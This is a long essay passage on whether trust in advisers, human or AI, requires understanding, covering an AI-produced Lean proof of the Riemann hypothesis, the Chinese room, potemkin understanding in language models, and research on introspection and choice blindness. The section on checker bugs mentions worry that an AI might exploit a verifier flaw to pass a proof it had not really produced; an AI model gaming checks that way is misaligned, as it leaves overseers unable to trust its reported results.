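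Hills's argument does not extend easily to ordinary factual advice. A nurse who gives a child the dose that a reliable program recommends may not know why the dose is right, but she still acts for the right reason, which is that the child is ill and the medicine will help. Her ignorance of the chemistry does not distort her motive.

But much practical advice mixes facts with values. A program that recommends ending a dying man's chemotherapy has to estimate how long he would live with and without it, and somebody has to decide how much an extra month of life with nausea is worth to him. A doctor can defer to the program on the estimates without losing any moral worth, but Hills's complaint applies if she also defers on the value judgment. A program that gave the estimates and left the weighing to the doctor and the patient would avoid this problem.

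### A proof that nobody yet understands

Mathematicians also complain about right answers that come without understanding, though their subject is not a moral one. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer higher up the number line. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains it as the claim that the primes never stray too far from the pattern mathematicians expect on average. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for this number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

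Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several separate checkers then accepted the proof.

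The checks had to be thorough because a checker can have faults. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's core program and other checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen one try without being asked. Breitner's own checker, which the community used on Alpöge's proof, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. So mathematicians can be sure of the result without any record of how often Claude is right, and before they understand why the result holds, though they do understand well why the checkers work.

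De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that mathematicians have prized proofs because anyone can, in principle, check one without trusting anybody else. That is hardly realistic for the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17 million lines of code. Someone who read a line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no ordinary paper with the code. Alpöge said a written version would run to about 60,000 pages.

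Mathematicians do understand part of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, all have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some simple exceptions. Under the estimate, certain sums over the primes stay below x raised to a power only slightly greater than 1/2, for stretches of arbitrarily large numbers x. If there were a zero with real part 0.6, the sums would sometimes grow to roughly x to the power 0.6, which would exceed that limit. Zeros also come in pairs symmetric about the 1/2 line, so ruling them out on one side rules them out on the other.

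People can therefore see why the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but they have much more trouble seeing why the estimate is true. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) offered a short derivation on 2 December, building on other people's simplification and exposition of the proof, but did not derive the central arithmetic bound. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard on the general complaint: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

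### What mathematicians say is missing

Two months before Alpöge's release, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) responded in *After Math* by distinguishing two ideas of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check, and it gives certainty. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use elsewhere. Human mathematicians could hardly produce a huge logical proof without understanding it, so the two usually came together. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that an AI that supplies only a logical proof has not really solved the problem.

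That conclusion stretches the word "solved". Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". Those results now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands Alpöge's proof. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing when they say that mathematicians wanted more than certainty. They also acknowledge the opposite failure, in which a mathematician has a grand idea but leaves the proof too incomplete for others to build on.

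Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, foresaw a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain (*Mathematics in the age of AI*, 2026). He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the subject. Lean helps with verification. Tao thinks the last stage is the most valuable because that is when mathematicians find a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". He also warns that an AI could polish an explanation too much. Human authors tend to slow down or apologise at the hard steps, which shows readers where to pay attention.

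Some of this value is clearly practical. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding cannot tell which questions they need to ask. The warfarin patient who never thought of vitamin tablets had that problem. The hundreds of conditional results show that an answer without an explanation can be useful too, at least when earlier mathematicians understood enough to prepare for it. Cohn accepts that people are curious and that understanding helps make life meaningful, but he calls its usefulness the deeper reason for caring about it. His argument therefore gives little support to the view that understanding is worth having for itself.

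Sanderson (2026) comes closer to that view. *If math is more than proof* reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for their true goal, human understanding. Sanderson wants universities to credit new and compelling explanations much as they credit new proofs. A mathematician whose goal was human understanding would still have work to do even if an AI could answer and prove whatever anyone asked.

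### Rules for authors who may not understand their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its requirements for 2027 because of the same concern. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why anyone studies them. The organisers worried about a flood of papers, a fall in their quality, and speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

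Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly so that authors have to stand behind their work. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

Each paper also needs a video in which at least one author explains it. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should run 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the technical difficulties. An AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to appear on screen and give the talk. The video cannot correct an error in the paper or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

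So the conference can turn away a correct and important result because its authors cannot explain it. This rule makes sense for a meeting where researchers come to learn from one another, but it would be strange if the only aim were to collect true theorems. The talk is a rough test of understanding, since an author may understand a proof perfectly and still present it badly, or may present it well by rehearsing an AI's script.

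### Trusting an adviser and learning from one

Understanding is worth having for itself, but that is no reason to expect an adviser to be right. When mathematicians understand why the Riemann hypothesis holds, they will have gained a great deal, but they will have no more reason to accept it than they have now. Understanding can also involve falsehoods. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, draws on philosophers who think that people often understand things through models that are not strictly true. Such a model may be an excellent way to learn how an AI system works, but a patient's feeling that she has learned from it does not show that the system's advice is right.

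An adviser can still earn trust as a teacher. A student has good grounds to trust a Socratic authority, in Jäger's sense, to help her understand a subject if that teacher's earlier students came to understand it. Teaching is a different ability from deciding correctly and has a separate track record, so a brilliant diagnostician may be hopeless at teaching.

Understanding is a different good from accuracy, and the two compete only when people cannot get both. People often can, by taking the answer from one source and the explanation from another, or by waiting for the explanation. Mathematicians can use Alpöge's result now and spend years finding out why it is true. Hinton's cancer patient can choose the surgeon who cures 90% and read about her tumour afterwards. If she chooses a surgeon with a lower cure rate just to understand her treatment, she gives up some of her chance of a cure for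 an explanation she might have got later.

If Hills is right, moral worth is harder to acquire later, because it depends on a person's reasons when she acts. Eleanor may come to understand next year why eating meat is wrong, but that will not change her reasons for giving it up.

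## The view that an adviser must itself understand

Patients who do not understand their treatment usually assume that their doctor does. A patient who takes warfarin can rely on someone else to understand the chemistry of vitamin K, but she would be alarmed to learn that her doctor had memorised a list of forbidden foods without knowing what they had in common, even if the list was right.

Some people think we trust a doctor partly because the doctor understands why a treatment is right. They see good reason for alarm when advice comes from a system that only produces right answers and lacks this understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026) quotes Linda Zagzebski's remark that people who want an expert look for someone who understands the subject, "since such a person is likely to be a reliable problem solver". This suggests that understanding is one more sign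 of reliability. A stronger form of the view holds that a machine could give all the same answers as a doctor and still not deserve the same trust.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives the best-known argument that right answers do not require understanding. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. A program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

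Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. Following the rules, he identifies symbols by their shapes alone and hands out other symbols in response. He does not know that the people outside are passing in stories and questions and reading the symbols he hands back as answers. In time the rules become so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

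A common reply is that Searle is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would contain the entire system but still not know which symbol means hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a further reply, that running the program might create a second mind distinct from Searle's. If somebody asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the answer would not give Searle's height. David Cole takes this as a sign that any mind answering is not Searle's. This reply exposes a weakness in the argument, because Searle can only report what he himself fails to understand, but it does not show that a second mind exists.

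Other critics suggest that a computer could perhaps understand the word "hamburger" if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms, since people know what hamburgers are partly from seeing and eating them. Searle replies that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot's head is the wrong link between the symbols and the world, and that another link might work. Critics also suggest that the program might copy every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines doing the same with water pipes and valves, and finds it absurd that plumbing could understand Chinese. But this reply relies on an intuition about plumbing, not on what he would notice from inside the room. He also accepts that some machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he allows that materials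 other than brain tissue might do the same job.

The reply to Searle that matters most for trust is that we know other people understand only from how they behave, so we should judge computers the same way. Searle quickly dismisses it, saying that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That is a fair answer from a philosopher of mind, but a patient choosing an adviser needs to know how to tell whether the adviser understands, and in Searle's example she could not tell from the answers.

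### The explanatory gap

Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) compares the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Levine argues that once physicists have shown how moving molecules do everything heat does, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand, nothing about heat is left to explain. The firing of C-fibres similarly explains what pain does, such as making someone pull a hand away from a pin, but it does not explain why pain feels the way it does. Levine calls this an explanatory gap.

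Levine's gap is in what people can explain about pain, and he does not conclude from it that pain is something over and above the body. The gap also limits what people can find out. Suppose we met aliens who behaved just as we do when hurt, but whose nervous systems ran on fluid and opened "D-valves" where ours fire C-fibres. Levine argues that even if human pain is the firing of C-fibres, we could not tell whether the aliens felt pain, because we have no way to know how similar to us a creature has to be to feel it. Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* reports that in later work Levine increasingly doubts that a purely physical account can close the gap.

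Understanding can also come with a feeling, as when a proof suddenly makes sense. An engineer with a complete description of a diagnostic system could trace every step from scan to diagnosis and still not know whether the system felt anything. This problem is not unique to machines, because a complete description of a doctor's brain would not explain why her understanding feels like anything either.

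### What these arguments would have to prove

Suppose that the people outside Searle's room pass in patients' symptoms, and that his rulebook matches a good Chinese-speaking doctor as closely as the original rulebook matched a native speaker. The patients would do just as well with the room as with the doctor. The room would be more dangerous if it had a worse rulebook, one that let Searle copy out a misprint that turned 5 milligrams into 500 without noticing. A rulebook that matched the doctor would include rules for querying an absurd dose.

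To show that the room is less reliable, Searle would have to add that no program without understanding can match a person who has it, but he assumes that one can. Stevan Harnad has come closer to this claim by asking whether any machine could pass for a Chinese speaker without the senses and movements that people rely on. The prediction that none could looks much less plausible now that language models without bodies converse fluently in Chinese.

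To support the view that an adviser must itself understand, Levine would have to show that the feeling of understanding changes what an adviser decides. His argument doesn't support this, since he grants that a physical account can explain what pain does. Philosophers' "zombies" are imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no predator or mate could have told them apart from conscious people. A patient comparing cure rates also could not tell a zombie doctor from a conscious one.

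Both arguments might still matter for the fuller kind of trust, which depends on good will. Searle in his room does not know that there is a patient, so he cannot wish her well or take care because she is relying on him. But knowing that somebody depends on him is different from knowing why her treatment works. The doctors who first prescribed lithium could care about their patients without knowing how the drug steadied their moods. Neither Searle nor Levine shows that trust requires a conscious grasp of why the advice is right, so someone who holds that view needs a separate argument.

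### Competence without comprehension

Before there were electronic computers, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living and had to understand arithmetic. Alan Turing realised that a machine could do the same work in steps so simple that they required no understanding. *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012), an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett for The Atlantic, compares this with Darwin's discovery of natural selection, which produced wings without any grasp of flight. In a talk for Big Think, Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". In his view, comprehension results from having many competences and is not an independent source of them. He says that people have this backwards when they send their children to university for comprehension because they think competence comes from it.

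If Dennett is right, a doctor understands an illness because she can diagnose it, explain it, recognise exceptions and correct a student's mistakes, and a machine that could do all of this would understand it too. A program that can only label scans would, on his view, understand very little.

People who say that an adviser must understand may mean that it needs conscious grasp, which Searle emphasised in later work. Or they may mean that it needs a working understanding, the ability to answer "what if" questions and handle new cases because it has grasped how things depend on each other. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a driver who knows only that she should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that fluid carries heat away from the engine and that a faulty thermostat can stop it circulating, so he can predict which repair will work. By Searle's stipulation,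 the Chinese room would pass any written test of working understanding.

However, Queloz and Beckmann think working understanding is more than competence. On their account, understanding is having an internal model of how a subject fits together, and this model keeps someone competent when circumstances change. Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had grasped the shape of their orbits, whereas Achilles was formidable in battle largely because of his strength and reflexes.

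### Why understanding should carry over to new cases

The best argument for requiring an adviser to understand starts with the fact that two advisers can have the same record but work in very different ways. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 2 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or half that if the patient's kidneys work half as well. One program stores 1,000 past patients and copies the dose of the most similar one. Another has learned the rule. The past patients all weighed between 50 and 100 kilograms, and for patients like them both programs are nearly always right. Then a 30-kilogram woman with healthy kidneys arrives, who needs 60 milligrams. The program with the rule gives her 60, but the other copies the dose of a 50-kilogram patient and gives her 100.

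Queloz and Beckmann explain the difference by how briefly a model lets someone describe the data. Let L(D) be the length of the data written out in full, L(M) the length of the model, and L(D | M) the length of whatever still has to be written down once the model is known. The model compresses the data if:

L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

With the dosing rule, the 1,000 doses don't need to be stored, because they can be calculated from the patients' weights and kidney results. A copy of the old records takes as much space as the original. Likewise, Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations to three laws. The laws also hold for Uranus, which was discovered long after both men had died and whose motion couldn't have been predicted from Brahe's tables alone.

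Compression is not enough for understanding, since a stenographer could shorten Brahe's tables by copying them in shorthand and learn nothing about the planets. The model has to capture how the subject works. A short model is also less likely than a long one to include coincidences in the past data, so it should do better on future cases. But if the 30-kilogram patient is a child, and children clear the drug faster than adults, the rule will give the wrong dose too. An adviser who knew why weight matters might also have known to ask about age.

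A second part of the argument is that people can test for understanding quickly. Instead of waiting for thousands of results, an examiner can ask what the dose would be if the patient's kidneys worked half as well. Queloz and Beckmann also recommend posing hard cases and asking for the underlying principle. Errors are useful evidence too, because someone who understands a subject tends to make mistakes in a pattern that reflects the limits of her model, while someone without understanding fails erratically.

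### Whether understanding is only a sign of reliability

Queloz and Beckmann themselves argue that the concept of understanding is a proxy for competence that lasts in new situations. They say people developed the concept because they needed to know whom to trust and learn from, often before they had seen much of a person's work. On this account, understanding matters for trust because advisers who have it are more likely to be right.

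Someone who thinks a record is enough could go further and say that a "what if" question is just a made-up test case. The examiner has to know the right answer, and if she asks a hundred such questions and counts the correct replies, she has another record.

The examiner is also trying to find out how the adviser works, so that she can judge how it will do on cases she has not asked about. Suppose half of the dosing programs with good records have found the rule and half copy old cases. On new kinds of patient, those with the rule are right 90% of the time and the copiers 40%, so a program picked at random is right 65% of the time. The examiner then asks a hard question that 90% of the programs with the rule and 20% of the copiers answer correctly. Programs that pass will be right about 81% of the time on new kinds of patient.

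Understanding therefore provides evidence that an ordinary track record does not, but it is still evidence about how often the adviser will be right. If a program that understood nothing were certain to be right in every case, old or new, this argument would give no reason to prefer one that understood. People who still preferred the program that understood must want an adviser that consciously grasps the reasons for a decision, or one that cares.

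The argument also doesn't support requiring explanations. According to Queloz and Beckmann, human understanding tends to be simple and elegant partly because people have limited memories and need to show what they know and teach it to others. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't need an understanding that is easy to teach. It may end up with what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which predicts very well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. Hinton's black-box surgeon might understand cancer in this sense without being able to explain any operation it performs.

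### Explaining a concept and then misusing it

Tests of understanding work only if advisers who lack it tend to fail them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that tests designed for people may not work on language models. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a few good questions are enough to find it.

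Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Anyone who answers every question in a keystone correctly must understand the concept, because each incorrect interpretation that people might have leads to at least one wrong answer. A keystone contains no more questions than it needs to rule out those interpretations. A language model may misinterpret the concept in a way that people would not, so it can answer every question in the keystone correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

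"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models, released in 2024 and early 2025, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether an example fitted it in just over a quarter of cases, where guessing would be wrong in half. They also failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it did not.

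These failure rates are hard to interpret because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That judgment is convincing for the rhyme, but plenty of students can define a concept in game theory and then get an exercise on it wrong.

In a second test, each model generated either an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But consistency did not guarantee correct use. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself about 2% of the time but failed about half of the editing tasks.

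In the dosing example, suppose that 80% of the copiers could pass the examiner's test by reciting a textbook explanation. Programs that passed would then be right about 66% of the time on new kinds of patient, compared with 65% for programs picked at random. Adding a few exercises to the test may not solve the problem. In a study by Mancoridis and colleagues, models that had also classified several examples correctly did only modestly better on further examples.

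Newer models are far more capable than these seven, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often a current model misuses a concept. But a correct definition is still good evidence of understanding only if models that can give one usually use the concept correctly, and someone has to check that for each new model.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) credits current models with substantial functional understanding in limited domains, but not with the human kind that comes with experience. It recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably perform instead of whether it has a mind. This is good advice for a hospital that wants help with a familiar task, but it is less useful when the task is unfamiliar, because nobody yet knows whether the model can perform it reliably.

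### Signs of understanding inside a model

Researchers can also look for understanding inside a model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, review attempts to reverse-engineer the computations in language models. They distinguish three levels of understanding: having a concept, connecting concepts into facts about the world, and grasping a principle that links many facts.

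Their main example of a concept is a pattern of activity that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The pattern appeared when the model processed a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text that mentioned it in any of several languages, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the pattern helps to produce talk of the bridge rather than merely accompanying it.

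Some of the evidence that networks learn principles comes from a phenomenon called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and seems to stop improving, then abruptly starts getting new examples right. It usually becomes simpler inside at the same time, much as if the dosing program's 1,000 patients had been replaced by the rule. The best-studied case is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock.

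Learning clock arithmetic falls far short of understanding a treatment, and having a concept of a bridge takes little understanding. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that language models keep using memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts alongside these more sophisticated mechanisms. That could explain how a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it, if different mechanisms handle the two tasks.

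On this view, a model may understand one patient's case and not the next. A dosing program might calculate the dose in proportion to weight for most patients and copy old records for a few. A doctor couldn't necessarily tell which it had done from a right answer or from the program's own account of its reasoning. She could check by changing only the weight in her patient's file and seeing whether the dose changes in proportion.

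## Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A human adviser who explains a decision has an advantage over a black box if the explanation gives the real reasons for it. Listeners can then spot a doctor's bad reason and predict what the doctor will do with the next patient. But if people unknowingly make up plausible reasons after deciding, a doctor who explains a diagnosis may be as opaque as a program that only prints one.

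Whether stated reasons are the real ones matters more to some of the views than to others. London and Baron don't need faithful explanations, since they judge advisers by results. Someone who reads reasons to catch mistakes needs a faithful account whenever the mistake lies in how the adviser reached the decision. A borrower who is owed reasons has a complaint if the bank gives her false ones. A patient who only wants to understand her treatment needs the truth about the treatment, but may not care how her doctor decided on it.

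### What people know about their own reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

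In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when someone later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

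The most informative experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, compared people's reports of what had influenced their judgments with the guesses of outsiders. Women read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers could work out a detail's actual influence by comparing readers who were given it with readers who were not.

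For ratings of intelligence, the reports matched the actual influences almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. People who had never seen the file and only guessed how such details would affect them gave much the same answers as the readers and were about as accurate.

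Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgement by picking causes that seem plausible, not by remembering how they made it. Their explanations are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. If that is true of doctors, their explanations may often be correct, because medical training teaches them which symptoms ought to matter. But a patient could then learn nearly as much from a textbook's account of what usually leads doctors to such a diagnosis, so the doctor's explanation would add little about this particular decision.

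The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data found evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article, argues that researchers have confused introspecting on a decision with knowing what caused it. A shopper might report accurately that the last pair felt smoothest without knowing that it felt smoothest because it came last. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does little to help someone taking the shopper's advice, who would want to know that a different arrangement would have led to a different recommendation.

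### Reasons for choices people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be the real ones. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

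Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%, at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have noticed raised the total to no more than 26%. Some of the reasons participants gave plainly came from the wrong photograph. For example, someone who had picked a blonde cited the dark hair of the woman now in front of them. Other reasons plainly came from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Most were too general to assign to either face.

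*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted or smelled two varieties, chose one, and then sampled what they thought was the same one again while explaining their choice. They detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes the effect as widely replicated, including in moral decisions.

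These experiments show that a listener cannot easily tell reasons given for a swapped choice from reasons given for a real one. They do not show that the reasons for real choices are false, because nobody checked those. Independent raters found the reasons for swapped faces just as emotional, specific and confident as the reasons for faces people had actually chosen. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) then compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, using word counts and a statistical measure of meaning, and found very few differences. A patient who trusts a doctor's explanation because it is detailed and confident may be relying on qualities that invented reasons also have.

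Later work has cast doubt on whether the participants were fooled. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the task with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not the person reported anything, and participants often failed to report swaps they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to speak up. These participants had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice, so they may have noticed more than people who watched a card trick. Wider pupils might also reflect surprise that people weren't aware of.

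If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know their own choices better than the original experiments suggested. But that would also mean some participants knowingly gave reasons for a choice they had not made, to avoid an awkward moment. Doctors and officials face similar moments when asked to explain their decisions, and might do the same.

### When people do know their reasons

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted each person's choices.

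The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films where people later had to watch the trailer for one of their choices. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the typical range in earlier research. Many people in the home studies had considered only one feature, which made an accurate report easy, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly.

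Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison with outsiders, but gave the outsiders a better chance by showing them all of a person's choices and paying them for guessing that person's weights accurately. The people who had made the choices were still more accurate. This suggests that they knew something about their own thinking that they could not have inferred just by watching themselves choose.

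These results conflict less with the stockings study than they seem to. The participants reported on nine features the researchers had listed, and nobody asked them whether it mattered that a home appeared on the left of the screen. If the pairs of stockings had differed, a shopper in 1977 might also have described accurately how she weighed sheerness against softness. So a doctor's account of how she weighed a patient's age against the size of a tumour probably deserves some confidence, though her assurance that nothing else influenced her deserves less.

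### The feeling of understanding a human decision

People may overrate human explanations partly because they think they understand human decisions before hearing any explanation. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested this with three groups of about 400 people. The first group considered how a judge or an algorithm estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, the second how a recruiter or an algorithm assesses video interviews, and the third how a radiologist or an algorithm diagnoses arthritis from scans. Half of each group rated their understanding straight away, from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The other half first had to explain the process in detail and mark any gaps in their knowledge.

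| Human decision-maker | Human, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding straight away thought they understood the human much better than the algorithm. Those who had first tried to explain how the decisions were made gave lower ratings for both, especially for the human. The gap between judge and algorithm was 1.39 points in the first group and 0.19 in the second. The recruiter still led the algorithm by 0.80 points in the second group, so an illusion of understanding may not account for the whole difference. Many people have been through a job interview and have some idea of what recruiters look for.

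Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. To test this, they told some people that estimating a prisoner's risk is easy for ordinary people and told others that it is very hard. The first group rated their understanding of the judge at 4.64 and the second at 3.76. The groups hardly differed in how well they thought they understood the algorithm, at 3.96 and 3.99. People's confidence in their own method affected how well they thought they understood the judge, although they had learned nothing about judges.

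In a second test, some people described how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm before rating their own understanding. This lowered the average rating for the radiologist from 4.17 to 3.25. It did not lower the rating for the algorithm, presumably because few people had assumed that it thought like them.

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found the same illusion about medical decisions in experiments with 2,699 people. The illusion made participants more reluctant to use an algorithm than a human provider. A brief intervention that increased their sense of understanding the algorithm also made them more willing to use it. But the judge experiment showed that a sense of understanding is unreliable. Patients who avoid an algorithm because they feel they understand doctors better may be overestimating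 how well they understand doctors.

The experiments gave people no information about how any particular decision-maker worked, whereas a patient can question her radiologist, and the answers may give her some real understanding. Still, the results undermine one common reason for preferring human advisers, which is that we already know roughly how they think.

### The double-standard dispute

Zerilli and colleagues use evidence of this kind to argue that people apply a double standard. Critics reject algorithms for being opaque, but human advisers are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards without realising it. If society accepts a judge's ordinary statement of reasons, it should accept something similar from an algorithm instead of demanding a full account of its workings. Zerilli suggests testing whether an algorithm's explanations let people predict its decisions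 at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that this overlooks how giving a reason affects what people do afterwards. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience commits herself to that standard. If she hires someone with even less experience the next day, colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she has a motive to make experience count from then on, even if something else drove the first decision. A separate program that explains a black box does not influence the system's later decisions in this way. It might report that a system rated a prisoner as high-risk because of his age when the system had used his ethnicity, and the system would go on using ethnicity until a person noticed.

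Peters finds support in the choice-blindness experiments themselves. When people who had explained a swapped choice later saw the same pair of faces, they tended to pick the face they had given reasons for rather than the one they had originally preferred. In a study of political opinions, attitude changes that began with a swapped answer were still present a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for the answer.

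This is a good reason to think human explanations can become more faithful over time, but it doesn't help the person who has just received one. If the recruiter rejected an applicant for his accent but told him he lacked experience, her explanation is still false even if she later applies the experience rule consistently. She might also apply the rule strictly to applicants with that accent and leniently to everyone else. Colleagues would notice only if they compared many of her decisions, and most people see only their own case.

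Peters also considers one program that explains another, but a language model can write out its own reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning can influence the answer. Reasons it gives early in a conversation can also affect what it recommends later. This is a little like the recruiter's commitment, although it may not last into the next conversation, and nobody has shown that it works as well.

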